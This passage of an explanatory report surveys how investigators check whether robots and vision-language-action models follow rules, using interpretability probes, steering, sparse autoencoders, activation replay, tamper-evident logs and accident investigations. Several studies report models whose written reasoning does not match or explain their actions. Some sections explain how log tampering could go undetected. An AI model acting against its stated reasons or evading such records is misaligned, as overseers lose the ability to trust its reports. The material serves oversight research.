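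Foutter and colleagues then edited 66 scenes to add a sudden hazard, such as a fire on the road or a falling cyclist. The third version's path was an appropriate response in 21 scenes, and its text was in 12. The text identified the hazard and correctly gave it as the reason for the response in only five scenes, so it did not explain most of the appropriate paths.

The researchers call this a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo 1.5, a leading driving model, but the difference is only about two scenes. When they added a cyclist to one scene, the version without Pinocchio's rewards wrote that the car should slow down but then predicted a path in which it sped up. None of the models controlled a car in these tests.

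A model could pass all five checks and still compute its path without using the text. To rule that out, an experimenter would have to change part of the text, for example from "keep lane" to "turn right", and see whether the path turns right. Foutter and colleagues call the property this would test *mechanistic faithfulness*. They prove that a model with this property would pass all five checks if the judge made no mistakes.

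### What a probe can find in the activations

When the model's text doesn't reliably show what caused an action, an investigator can examine the model's activations instead. The findings can support three different claims, illustrated here with the concept "metal" and the robot that microwaved the steel bowl.

| Claim | What it means for the bowl | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is decodable | The activations contain information about whether a bowl is metal | Train a program to read it from the activations, then try new bowls |
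| The concept influences actions | Changing that information changes what the robot does with bowls | Alter the activations while the robot works |
| The concept explains this action | The robot microwaved this bowl because the information was missing or too weak | Return to that moment, strengthen the information and see whether the robot leaves the bowl out |

A *probe* is a small program that learns to read one piece of information from the activations. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. If h is the list of activations, the probe estimates the probability that the bowl is metal as

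σ(w · h + b)

where training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ again keeps the result between 0 and 1.

If a probe works on new bowls, the activations contain something that correlates with metal. The probe may have learned to detect shininess, in which case it would misclassify a glazed ceramic bowl as metal. The probe's accuracy also doesn't show that the rest of the network uses the information.

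Grant, Zhao and Wang (*Not All Features Are Created Equal*, 2026) found that a VLA's activations can contain information that has little effect on its behaviour. They tested five VLAs with several kinds of prompt, including correct instructions, blank ones and instructions *not* to do a task. In every VLA, a probe could identify the kind of prompt with over 99% accuracy. Yet when they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 runs (97%), compared with 86.7% when given the ordinary instruction.

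Blanking the instruction reduced π0.5's success more on tasks where the scene leaves the goal unclear. Success fell from 92.6% to 5.8% on a group of those tasks, and from 91.0% to 31.6% on a group where the scene gives strong clues about what to do.

Grant and colleagues' result suggests that a probe may not be a reliable check on whether a robot will follow a standing rule, though they did not test such rules. A probe might detect "no metal in the microwave" in a robot's activations just before the robot breaks that rule.

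### Steering with groups of neurons

To show that a concept influences actions, researchers change the network's activations while it is running, a method called *steering*. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, using neurons they could link to words. Each neuron adds a fixed pattern to the network's activations, in an amount that depends on the input, and software can translate that pattern into the words it makes most likely. The researchers grouped neurons linked to words such as "fast", "slow" or "up", then fixed the values of one group at a time.

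In simulation with OpenVLA, activating the "fast" group of neurons made the arm's movements 28% larger on average than activating the "slow" group. The difference varied widely with the number of neurons and the strength of the change. Activating "up" neurons in only the early layers had almost no effect on the arm's movement, while activating them in only the late layers had nearly as much effect as using all layers.

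The researchers also tested the method on a physical arm controlled by π0-FAST. They fine-tuned the VLA on demonstrations that varied in height or speed, with instructions that mentioned neither. When the arm carried a toy penguin to a basket, the "low" group of neurons produced the lowest movements over ten runs. The "high" group made little difference. Random groups also had little effect, which suggests that the "low" result depended on choosing neurons with the right meaning.

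The speed test gave similar results, with a clear effect from "slow" but not from "fast". In that test, however, the arm carried out only the unsteered actions, while the software calculated at each moment what the steered network would have done.

Häon and colleagues warn that their groups of neurons can mix different behaviours, such as "slow and careful" and "slow and stuck". A neuron's meaning can also change from one model or task to another. An engineer who relied on a "slow" group to keep a robot gentle around people would need to retest the group after each round of fine-tuning.

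### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network meant to separate them. It converts the activations into a longer list of *features*, nearly all of them zero at any moment, each meant to represent one thing. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) converted 4,096 of OpenVLA's activations into 32,768 features, with about 64 nonzero at a time. The SAE can also approximately reconstruct the original activations from the features.

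An experimenter can change one feature by multiplying its value by a number α. If zᵢ is the feature's value and dᵢ is the pattern it contributes to the activations h, the new activations are

h′ = h + (α − 1)zᵢdᵢ

Setting α to 0 removes the feature, setting it to 1 changes nothing, and larger values strengthen the feature.

Researchers who study language models can often name a feature by reading the texts that activate it. A VLA outputs movements instead of text, so Jin and colleagues looked for features whose values changed at recurring events, such as the gripper closing on a bowl. They then removed one feature at a time and measured task success in simulation. The ranges below cover the layers they tested.

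| Part of the VLA | Success with nothing removed | After removing an event-linked feature | After removing a random feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, near the output | 68.0% | 48.8% | 68.7% |
| π0.5, image and language part | 96.7–96.8% | 94.2–96.0% | 95.8–96.3% |
| π0.5, action part | 96.4% | 0–15.2% | 73.0–95.7% |

The OpenVLA result shows that event-linked features influence the robot's behaviour more than random ones do. In π0.5's action part, removing features that were simply very active did as much damage as removing event-linked ones. The robot needs those features to work, but this doesn't show what they represent. In both VLAs, removing features selected for one task usually reduced success on other tasks by about as much, which suggests that the features support movement in general.

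Strengthening a feature was more informative. On two simulated tasks, multiplying a single feature by 1.5 made π0.5 lift a bowl higher, by an average of 6.1 cm in one case and 7.2 cm in the other, and the robot completed the task in all 50 trials. One of these two features came from the random sample, so the search for event-linked features had not found it.

On a physical robot, Jin and colleagues asked π0.5 to approach either red or yellow chips. Suppressing features in one layer of the model left the arm further from the requested chips, but the researchers could not reliably control which colour it approached. They say the meaning of individual features remains unclear.

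The list of features can also leave out information that the robot needs. In a layer near OpenVLA's output, activations rebuilt from the features captured 99.5% of the variation in the originals, but when the robot ran on them, its success rate fell from 68.0% to 34.8%. An investigator who looked only at the features could miss something that affects the arm.

### Replaying activations from another task

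Grant and colleagues made a much larger change. They recorded a VLA's activations during one task, then gave it a different scene and instruction and replaced its activations with the recorded ones at each step. If the recorded activations represented "pick up the cup", the arm should reach for the cup wherever it was in the new scene. If they represented positions, the arm should repeat the old movement.

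In 1,968 simulated runs, π0.5 repeated the old movement. Its actions were closer to the recorded task than to the new one 99.6% of the time. The rate was 99.8% for X-VLA, 96.4% for OpenVLA-OFT, 57.0% for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% for SmolVLA. These figures leave out steps where the action was about equally close to both tasks, which made up 60% of the steps for X-VLA and 0.3% for π0.5. Random changes of the same size produced the old movement no more often than chance.

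The researchers repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a physical arm. When the instruction was to put a soft toy in a bowl, they substituted activations recorded for stacking blocks, and the arm went for the blocks in all 26 runs. With the tasks reversed, it went for the toy in 18 of 26. The arm never did the other task without a substitution, and did so in only one of 48 runs with a random substitution.

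They then moved the recorded task's object 10–15 cm. In all 50 runs, the arm went to the object's old position and either closed on air or picked up whatever was there. The substituted activations therefore represented a place rather than an object. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that several VLAs reached for an object's remembered position after it had been moved.

The substitutions replaced activations in the part of π0.5 that generates movements, so they do not show how the robot selects a goal. In a separate test, Grant and colleagues gave the VLAs no instruction and edited the activations where the instruction would normally be. This made four of the five VLAs pursue the right goal, but the fifth, OpenVLA-OFT, did not respond to the edits.

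### Which claim a compliance finding needs

If a trace shows a steel bowl in a running microwave, an investigator can conclude that the robot broke the microwave rule without knowing anything about its activations. A robot that turned its burner off in time kept the stove rule, even if its text never mentioned the burner.

An investigator may want to know why the robot complied or failed. A robot may have left the steel bowl on the counter because of the rule, or because it couldn't grasp the bowl. The investigator has reason to expect it to leave the next steel bowl alone only if it was following the rule. Establishing that requires evidence that the rule explains this particular action, not just that a concept can influence actions. For example, activating "slow" neurons can slow an arm, but an arm that slows down near a person may be about to grasp something.

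The probes in Grant and colleagues' study could decode information about VLAs' instructions from their activations. The steering, feature and substitution experiments show that activations influence speed, height, goals and positions. Most of this evidence comes from simulation. None of these studies tested a standing rule or identified the concept that caused a particular breach.

An investigator could test whether the robot's "metal" feature had been too weak by returning the robot to the moment before it picked up the steel bowl and strengthening the feature. If the robot then left the bowl alone, that would suggest the feature had been too weak. The investigator would also have to show that an equally large random change did not have the same effect, because Jin and colleagues found that some changes stop a robot from working. The feature should also have been weaker in the original run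 than in runs where the robot correctly avoided metal.

This test requires saved copies of the camera images, the instruction, any text the network wrote and the exact version of the network. If the VLA chooses actions partly at random, the investigator also needs the random numbers it used. Grant and colleagues reused both the random numbers and the activations from the original run in their physical replays.

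## Records that let others reconstruct what the robot did

An investigator trying to find out why a steel bowl ended up in a running microwave depends on what the robot's software saved at the time. *Logging* means recording events as they happen. *Traceability* means linking those records so that someone can follow an action back to the instruction, camera image, rule and software version behind it. *Replay* means using the saved data to rebuild an earlier state or run a decision again.

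A robot can log a lot of data without making its actions traceable. A million images and a list of motor commands won't show which image the network was processing when it produced a particular command, unless the software also saved that link.

### A record of one kitchen action

Suppose a user says "heat the soup", and a minute later a robot with a planner turns on the microwave with a steel bowl inside. This invented record contains what an investigator would need to reconstruct that action.

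| Field | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number and time | 4,817; 18:42:07.3 | When did this happen, and is an earlier entry missing? |
| Instruction | "Heat the soup", spoken by user 1 at 18:41:02 | What did someone ask for, and who asked? |
| Observation | Image 90,233, area around the bowl; ceramic 0.7, steel 0.3 | What did the software detect, and from which data? |
| World state | Revision 212: bowl in microwave, door closed | Which facts did the planner receive? |
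| Proposed action | Turn on the microwave | What did the planner choose? |
| Model version and random seed | Planner 5.2, seed 118 | Which network chose it, and can someone run it again? |
| Rule | "No metal in a running microwave", version 3 | Which rule applied, and in which wording? |
| Guard's verdict | Contains metal: false; action allowed | Why did the guard not block the action? |
| Command and outcome | "On" sent at 18:42:07.4; power meter reads 1,100 watts at 18:42:08 | Did the microwave really start? |
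| Human intervention | Stop button pressed at 18:42:15 | Did a person step in? |
| Previous entry's digest | A short code calculated from entry 4,816 | Has anyone altered the earlier entries? |

Here the rule was correct and the guard checked it, but the software had mistaken the steel bowl for ceramic. The investigator can open image 90,233 to see whether the steel was visible. Without the observation and verdict fields, the investigator couldn't tell this accident from one caused by a missing rule, an old version of the rule or a crashed guard.

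*Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) proposes a format for the observation field. For each detected object, the software stores its position, a confidence for every possible class, and the evidence behind the detection. The evidence lists each sensor, how much it contributed and which region of its data mattered. Keeping all the confidences is useful in this case because recording only "ceramic" would omit the 30% for steel. The documentation for SEGB (Semantic Ethical Glass Box), a robot logging toolkit, describes similar links between an input, the component that interpreted it and the action that followed.

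### The ethical black box

Larger aircraft have carried flight data recorders since 1958. Early ones recorded navigation data, the positions of the control surfaces and how the pilots moved the controls. Modern ones record more than 1,000 quantities. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues drafted an open standard for a similar recorder for robots in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022). They call it "ethical" because they consider it irresponsible to deploy a social robot (one designed to interact with people) without a recorder.

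Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect what the robot does. Winfield and colleagues would also like robots to use these records to answer "Why did you just do that?", but they note that a robot reading its own recorder would break the one-way rule.

The recorder stores three types of record:

- one *meta data* record, which identifies the robot, its manufacturer, the recorder and a responsible person with contact details;
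- one *data data* record, which gives the number of stored records and the dates of the oldest and newest;
- many *robot data* records, which describe what the robot sensed and did.

A robot's data record can include camera frames, sound clips, the user's commands, the robot's replies, and a code for each decision, with a reason. It can also include the position the software commanded a motor to reach and the position the motor reached. If a burner stayed on, comparing the two could show whether the software never sent a command to turn the knob or the gripper failed to turn it.

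Nearly all of these fields are optional. A robot data record with only its length, the times and a checksum would meet the standard. The robot's version number is optional too. The draft has no field for standing rules or for the version of a neural network, though manufacturers can add their own fields. Manufacturers also choose their own decision codes, so the same code can mean different things on different robots.

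The suggested sampling rate is one reading every two seconds for motors and short-range sensors, and one camera frame every ten seconds. That may be enough for a slow wheeled robot, but it is too slow for checking some kitchen rules. In Fan and colleagues' tabletop runs, excessive contact forces typically lasted 0.05 seconds, so the recorder would catch only about one in 40 of them. At an approach speed of 2 m/s, every recorded distance would have to be at least 2.5 m to prove that the robot had stayed at least 0.5 m from people between readings.

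When the storage is full, the recorder overwrites its oldest records. A robot that keeps working after an accident will eventually erase the evidence, so someone has to stop the robot or copy the data before that happens.

Winfield and colleagues describe the recorder as secure, but the draft protects each record only with a non-cryptographic checksum. The checksum can reveal accidental damage, but anyone who edits a record can calculate a new one. They published this draft, version 0.1, to invite comments, and it still contains errors. In its sample log, one user command has a timestamp about 11 seconds earlier than the entry before it, probably because of a copying mistake. In a real log, an investigator would have to work out whether the clock had jumped or someone had inserted the entry.

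### A recorder for different robots

Mitrevski, Thoduka and colleagues (2022), in *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments*, built a prototype recorder for hospital robots that move beds and trolleys. It is a separate device with its own power supply and reads the robot's internal messages without interfering. Robots use many message formats, so a configuration file lists the channels to read, the variables to save and the maximum rate for each. To move the recorder to another robot, an engineer edits this file and writes a *filter* for any new type of connection.

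Each filter converts messages into a common format and can discard insignificant changes. The prototype runs on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, and saves the data on a memory card. The plan is to copy the data to a central server after the robot finishes a mission and returns to its charging station.

The filters save space but can remove evidence. Suppose a filter ignores changes in distance of less than 5 cm. If the last saved reading was 0.52 m and the next is 0.48 m, the filter discards the only reading that shows a breach of the 0.5 m rule. An investigator therefore needs the configuration file and the filter settings as well as the data. The recorder also uses its own clock when a message arrives without a time, so a delayed message could make an event appear to have happened later than it did.

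### Recording which facts the planner had

Raw sensor data doesn't show which facts a planner received when it chose an action. *Traceable World State* (Li, 2026) presents a format and software for saving those facts with their *provenance*, a record of which observation each one came from.

A *snapshot* lists the known objects, the relations between them and the observations that support both. Each snapshot has a revision number. The software never edits an old snapshot. Instead, an *update* adds, replaces or removes one object or relation and produces the next revision. When a robot moves a bowl, the history might look like this:

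| Revision | Update | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210 | Add "bowl on counter" | Image 90,101 | 0.98 |
| 211 | Remove "bowl on counter" | Image 90,230 | 0.97 |
| 212 | Add "bowl in microwave" | Image 90,233 | 0.95 |

The software rejects an update that refers to a missing object, cites a missing observation or starts from an outdated revision. These checks confirm that image 90,233 is on the list of observations, but not that it shows a bowl in a microwave.

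If the planner saves "212" with its decision, an investigator can start from the first snapshot, apply the updates in order and recover the facts the planner had. Li calls this *deterministic replay* because the same starting snapshot and updates always give the same result. The replay rebuilds a list of facts without running the planner or the robot again.

Li's software passes 38 tests under three versions of Python. The tests check, for example, that it rejects faulty updates and that replay gives the expected result. None of them involved a robot.

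Li also converted a household task of moving eight food items from a countertop into a cabinet. Replaying the updates put all eight in the cabinet, but only by changing their recorded locations. The test didn't use even a simulated robot, so it doesn't show whether such a record would match a real kitchen.

A larger test used 103 recorded runs of a simulated humanoid robot. The software logged 50 moments from each run, about one in 15 of the available frames, and replay recovered the final state every time. Li then damaged copies of each log by changing, deleting, swapping or duplicating records. The software detected the damage in all 412 cases. The software for a plain log, which checked only whether each line was readable, detected none. Li does not claim to have outperformed other protected logs. Other researchers cannot yet repeat these experiments from the code, because the repository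 was private when Li wrote the paper and did not contain the experiment scripts.

### Recording how the robot recognised an object

Laboratories that test medical products have to show that they carried out every step correctly. The TraceBot project aimed to give robots the audit trail that such laboratories need, according to its description on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects. *Open, Reproducible and Trustworthy Robot-Based Experiments with Virtual Labs* (Alt, Picklum and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting method, *semantic execution tracing*, which records what the robot did and how its software interpreted the scene.

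The robot's perception system, RoboKudo, combines many vision methods. It logs which methods it ran and in what order, their intermediate results, and why it switched between them. For the steel bowl, the log might show that one method returned "ceramic" with low confidence, that RoboKudo then tried another, and which answer it kept.

The robot also has a *digital twin*, a detailed simulation that copies its movements. Before an action, the software simulates the expected result. Afterwards, it compares the simulated result with what the cameras show and records any mismatch.

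A third component checks the steps and writes the audit trail. *RobAuditor* (Kenghagho, Weibel and colleagues, 2025) describes how this component selects checking programs that suit the action, the objects and the available sensors. Each program returns a yes-or-no verdict, a confidence level, an explanation and, where necessary, a recovery plan. A person can also request a check after the task has ended, so an investigator can use an old recording to answer a new question.

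RobAuditor also uses the digital twin to add detail to the trace before storing it. In one example, the robot's record shows a needle going into a bottle cap, but the simulation predicts that the needle would have broken. Such warnings are useful, but investigators need to be able to distinguish these predictions from sensor data. RobAuditor still needs the robot's program to report its own actions, because Kenghagho and colleagues had not yet integrated the component that would infer them from movement.

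Alt and colleagues say that their framework eliminates the "black-box problem". This is plausible for a robot with named vision methods and an explicit plan, but a VLA has no such steps to log between the image and the movement. They report no measurements of how well anyone can reconstruct events from these traces, and they only hypothesize that readable logs increase trust.

### Detecting changes to a log

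Someone who wants to hide a breach may edit the log afterwards. A *cryptographic hash function*, which turns any data into a short code called a *digest*, makes such edits easier to detect. The same data always gives the same digest, and in practice nobody can find different data that gives the same one. Alt and colleagues store each recorded episode under its digest, so an episode that is later changed no longer matches its digest.

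In a *hash chain*, the digest of each entry also depends on the digest before it. In simplified form, the digest of entry i is

hᵢ = H(i, hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

where H is the hash function and eᵢ is the content of the entry. Li's system uses a function called SHA-256, whose digests have 64 characters. The digests below are invented and much shorter.

Suppose the stove rule allows the burner to stay on for 120 seconds, and the robot left it on for 180. A forger changes the time in entry 1 to 18:41:30, so the burner appears to have been on for 90 seconds.

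| Entry | Original content | Original digest | Digest recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18:40:00, burner on | 7c1e | b902 |
| 2 | 18:42:00, soup hot | 03fa | 5d47 |
| 3 | 18:43:00, burner off | e68b | 19c0 |

The forger has not touched the content of entries 2 and 3, but their digests change because each one depends on the digest before it. If the forger edits only the time in entry 1, the entry no longer matches its stored digest. If the forger also replaces that digest, the new digest does not match the copy in entry 2.

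A forger who recalculates all three digests produces a chain with no internal errors. To detect the forgery, the owner needs an *anchor*, a copy of an earlier digest kept where the forger can't reach it. For example, if the robot sent "e68b" to the owner's phone after entry 3, the owner can see that it doesn't match the "19c0" now at the end of the log.

An anchor also reveals missing entries at the end of a log. If the forger deletes entry 3, the remaining two still form a valid chain, so Li's software would miss the deletion without an outside record of the final digest or the number of entries. An anchor protects only the entries made before it, so a robot that sends a digest once a minute leaves up to a minute of its log unprotected.

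The robot can also sign its digests with a secret key, so that a forger without the key cannot produce a valid replacement. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system that does this for software agents, which are language models that use tools such as files and web services. Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that whoever holds the key can sign a false record that no later check will detect. For a household robot, the key holder might be the manufacturer, which could have an interest in the outcome of an investigation.

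A signature also doesn't guarantee that a reading is correct. If the burner is on but its sensor is stuck on "off", the robot will add "burner off" to the chain and sign it. The signature will be valid and the chain intact, even though the record is wrong.

### What protection costs

In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) tested systems that protect logs of operating-system events on ordinary computers. One existing system, QuickLog2, used between 16% and 895% as much processor time as the programs it was recording. Under heavy load, existing loggers lost 31–98% of the events. The researchers' own system, Nitro, lost almost none and performed 10–25 times better in their stress tests.

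They did not test robots, whose logs may have fewer but much larger events. Lost events would matter in either case. If the logger drops an event before calculating its digest, the chain remains valid, and the gap can't be detected unless the robot had already numbered its events.

Nitro also replaces its key after every entry and overwrites the old one, so an intruder who takes control of the computer can't forge entries from before the break-in. This protection is useful for a robot that connects to the internet.

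Li's prototype would be too slow for a robot that makes 20 entries a second. Writing 500 entries took 52 seconds, but such a robot would produce that many in 25. The software rechecks the whole chain before it adds each entry, so the total time grows roughly with the square of the number of entries. Li suggests checking less often or adding entries in batches.

Protecting the log in Li's humanoid test added only 1.72% to its storage because the entries were large. The protection took up about 220 bytes per entry, and the entries averaged nearly 13,000 bytes. At that size, protection would have made up roughly a third of the log in Li's speed test, where an entry took up about 630 bytes in total.

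### Why a replayed network may choose a different action

An investigator can play back a recorded run without using the robot's neural network. Reproducing the robot's actions by rerunning the network on the saved inputs is harder, because the network may produce a different action even if nobody has altered the record.

Rerunning a VLA may not reproduce what the robot did, partly because the model's choices involve randomness. It can repeat a choice if given the same random numbers, but new ones may send the arm to the other side of the bowl.

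Computers also round the results of arithmetic, so the order of operations can change the answer. In a common number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A different graphics processor or software library may add the same numbers in a different order. If two actions have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the network selects. Alt and colleagues warn of such differences between computers even in physics simulators, and of small variations in timing.

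The manufacturer may also have updated the network. If so, repeating an earlier decision requires a saved copy of the old parameters, not just a version name.

To rerun one decision, an investigator needs the saved inputs, random numbers and exact network, as in the test of the robot's "metal" feature. The images must be exactly as the network received them, after any cropping or resizing. The investigator also needs the software library versions, the processor type and the action the network originally produced.

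The original action is the most important item in the record. If the software saved it, the investigator knows what the network output even if no rerun reproduces it.

Rerunning the network on the same inputs with *new* random numbers can also show how often it makes the same mistake. If it puts the steel bowl in the microwave in 40 of 100 reruns, the accident was likely. If it does so only once, the original run was probably bad luck, and a test with ten trials would usually have missed the problem.

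A whole run is harder to repeat than a single decision because once the arm moves differently than it did in the original run, the next saved image no longer matches its position. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's replay system for software agents had a similar problem. It could replay the language model's saved answers without contacting the model in all ten test scenarios, but only two of the ten tool-using tasks ran to completion because it did not also replay the tools' answers. For a robot, the equivalent of a tool's answer is what the cameras show after each movement, so the investigator needs a simulator that can generate the images the cameras would have recorded.

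Alt and colleagues package the simulator and all its software together and fix the random seeds, which makes repeated runs as similar as possible. They then compare runs by their sequence of steps, so a slightly different arm movement does not count as a failed replay. This comparison is enough to check, for example, whether the robot turned the burner off, but it could miss a difference of a few centimetres that matters for the distance rule.

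### Storage and the people in the recordings

The sample log in the ethical black box standard gives the length of a camera frame as 307,200. If this means bytes, recording one frame every ten seconds takes 2.7 GB a day. Recording every frame for a VLA that receives 20 a second would take about 530 GB a day, and an exact replay of its decisions would require all of them. The standard writes images as text with two characters per byte, which doubles both figures.

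One solution is to keep full data for a few hours and save it permanently only after an event such as the guard blocking an action or someone pressing the stop button. But the robot would then erase the images of any breach that nobody noticed. A small permanent log of the burner's state and the distance to the nearest person would at least preserve the evidence for those two rules.

A robot's recording of a kitchen also shows people eating and arguing, including guests who never agreed to be recorded. The ethical black box standard has fields for images and sound, but none for consent or a deletion date. Under the standard, new recordings overwrite old ones, but how soon this happens depends on storage size rather than anyone's wishes.

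Hash chains make deletion harder, because removing an image from an entry changes the entry's digest. Li's design avoids this by allowing images to be stored separately, with only a reference in the log. If the entry also contains the image's digest, the owner can delete the image without breaking the chain. An investigator will then know that an image existed, but not what it showed.

Seyedkazemi Ardebili's system can remove sensitive details and add a signed statement saying so. In his tests, it removed all 14 types of planted password and access key and left nine harmless lookalikes in place. Faces and voices are much harder to find than passwords, and removing them can destroy evidence. If a face is blurred, an investigator can still see how far the person was from the arm, but may no longer be able to tell who gave the robot its instruction.

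### Scoring audit traces

In *EmbodiedGovBench*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), who also designed the runtime governance layer, propose a way to score whether a robot leaves an adequate record. For each test scenario, the benchmark specifies which links the record must contain, such as the link between an action and the decision to permit it. The *audit completeness score* measures how much of the required record is present. Other measures count missing links and check whether the record identifies who or what authorised an action, and who or what was to blame for a failure.

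In the paper's kitchen example, a robot looking for a mug may open a cabinet only with a supervisor's approval. A planner that opens it without asking finds the mug but scores 0.6 for audit completeness, because its trace contains no decision about permission. A planner that asks first also finds the mug and scores 1.0.

Qin and colleagues built four planners, two of them simplified imitations of well-known designs, and scored them in 125 simulated household scenarios. In the 25 scenarios about restricted actions, three planners scored 0 for audit completeness and the fourth scored 1. The fourth was a copy of one of the others with several additions, including a component that logs the planner's decisions, so the result shows little except that the benchmark can detect whether a planner has one.

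It is also unclear why the planner without permission checks gets 0.6 in the kitchen example while its counterpart in the experiment gets 0. About a fifth of the scenarios contained a dilemma, and one type of dilemma was a deliberate gap in the log. The fourth planner still had a perfect score for audit completeness, so either no such gap occurred in those 25 scenarios or it did not lower the score.

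The benchmark also has a broader accountability score, which combines audit completeness with measures of how the robot responds to human intervention. The three planners without an audit log still scored between 0.39 and 0.57, although two of them detected none of the human requests to stop or change the task.

A complete trace can still contain false readings, because the benchmark checks whether the required links are present, not whether the robot's sensors are accurate. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown high scores to predict fewer incidents or better audits after deployment. They have not yet scored a VLA or a physical robot.

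## Investigations, outside observers and legal duties to keep records

An investigator who has a robot's log still has to interpret it and compare it with what people saw. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues propose a way to do this for robots that work among people in *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020). They base it on air accident investigation, which has had national agencies since 1915. Investigators use recorded data, company documents and interviews to try to establish what happened, why, and how to prevent a repeat.

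Air accident investigators keep their work separate from any attempt to assign blame. European rules reserve information from major accident investigations for improving safety, so nobody may use it to punish a pilot or sue an airline.

When a household robot fails, there may be no investigation. Winfield and colleagues imagine an elderly woman who collapses at home and whose care robot fails to call for help. Her family would depend on the manufacturer's goodwill to find out why, and the manufacturer might not have the tools to investigate.

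### A staged accident with a powered exoskeleton

The RoboTIPS project tests this approach by staging robot accidents with volunteers and then investigating them. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one that took place at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in February 2024. The robot was an exoskeleton, a powered frame strapped to both of the wearer's arms to help with lifting.

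In the scenario, a warehouse worker called Paul is wearing the exoskeleton when he argues with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul's manager advises him to take a break, but he goes back to lifting without waiting for another supervisor, and a box falls on his face. The hidden cause was a loss of power, which the researchers staged by disconnecting the exoskeleton at a safe moment.

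Only the volunteer playing Paul knew the whole story. The others knew their own roles and improvised their lines. Two investigators arrived afterwards, knowing only what type of robot was involved. They inspected the scene, interviewed six people, including a manufacturer's representative, and then examined the log from the exoskeleton's ethical black box. This recorder was designed to save 12 values every second, covering the wearer's muscle signals, the resulting commands to the elbow motors, and the position, torque and temperature of each elbow. A fault that day stopped it from saving the muscle signals.

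The scenario gave the witnesses the accounts below, and the log came from the exoskeleton itself.

| Source | The argument | The falling box |
|---|---|---|
| Paul | He did not push Mike | The exoskeleton stopped him from protecting his face |
| Mike | Paul pushed him, using the exoskeleton's extra strength | He had already gone home |
| Senior manager | – | Paul was upset and may have made a wrong movement |
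| Paramedic | – | The exoskeleton was so stiff that Paul's arm would not move |
| Log | No arm movement, but the muscle signals are missing | Every value drops to zero |

The investigators could not determine whether Paul had pushed Mike or Mike had tripped. The log suggested that Paul had not pushed him, but they had little confidence in this without the muscle signals. Even a complete log might not have settled the matter, because a shove can take less than a second.

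They were much more confident that the exoskeleton had lost power while Paul was lifting. Winfield and colleagues call the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence" of this, but they also recommend adding a regular "heartbeat" entry to the log, because a row of zeros could mean that the recorder had failed instead of the robot. The accounts of Paul and the paramedic support a loss of power, since a broken recorder would not have made the exoskeleton stiff.

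The investigators recommended a minimum distance between the wearer and other workers, and a rule that staff must obey an instruction to stop work or wait for a supervisor. They also recommended an alarm for failed muscle sensors, a fault nobody had planned, and a design that cannot freeze under load when the power fails.

The log was hard to read. The investigators had no exoskeleton expert on their team, and they wanted software that could plot the data or play it back. They thought they should have looked at the log before the interviews so that they could ask more specific questions. But they also saw a risk in reading it first, because a log can be persuasive even when it records only part of what happened.

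Because the accident was staged, the researchers knew its true cause and could confirm that the investigators found it. The exercise doesn't show how much the log contributed, because no second team investigated the same accident without it. The exercise also took a single day, and nobody has repeated it exactly.

The participants were also more cooperative than they might be after a real accident, when a witness could fear losing a job and a manufacturer could fear a lawsuit. In this case, the manufacturer helped to plan the event, and a co-author of the paper played its representative. The lead investigator, Carl Macrae, had helped to write the 2020 proposal that RoboTIPS was testing. The hidden fault was also easy to recognise because it left a row of zeros, which a neural network that mistakes steel for ceramic would not do.

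### What Cruise recorded and what it reported

Driverless cars have the longest public record of any robots that work among people, partly because US regulators require companies to report crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) introduced this requirement in a 2021 order. Under the version in force in October 2023, a company had to report certain crashes within one day of learning about them, then update the report on the tenth day and again if it later learned anything important. NHTSA also asked for a written description of what happened before, during and after the crash.

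NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024 describes how Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, reported a crash that happened on 2 October 2023. A hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit the pedestrian, who fell underneath it. It stopped, then started moving again and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres).

The car's behaviour after its first stop was on video. Cruise's written reports left it out for a month:

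- On 3 October, Cruise gave NHTSA a video that covered the whole incident. Later that day, it filed its one-day report, which did not mention the dragging.
- On 11 October, it filed its ten-day report, which did not mention the dragging either.
- On 3 November, it filed an updated report that described the dragging.

NHTSA asserted that Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed the first two reports. Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete reports, not for the crash itself.

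Tools that protect logs from tampering would not have prevented this, because nobody altered the video. Anyone who compared the video with the one-day report could have seen that the report was incomplete. If a regulator receives a recording and a written summary, someone has to check one against the other, but a busy office may read only the summary.

Cruise also reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. The order also required Cruise to describe, every 90 days, its software updates and the significant traffic violations it knew its cars had committed, including those that had not led to a citation. Cruise therefore had to report directly on whether its cars followed standing rules, but only for violations it had noticed. A car that misreads a road sign may not record the violation.

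The crash had much larger consequences for Cruise than the penalty. California revoked the company's licence to carry passengers without human drivers, and Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software (Chapman, 2024, *NHTSA: Cruise to pay $1.5M penalty*).

### How cameras on school buses caught Waymo's cars

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, and to stay stopped. Engineers could easily write this rule as a formula like those for Chinese traffic law. Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly broke the rule in Austin during the school year that began in August 2025, and cameras on the buses recorded them doing it.

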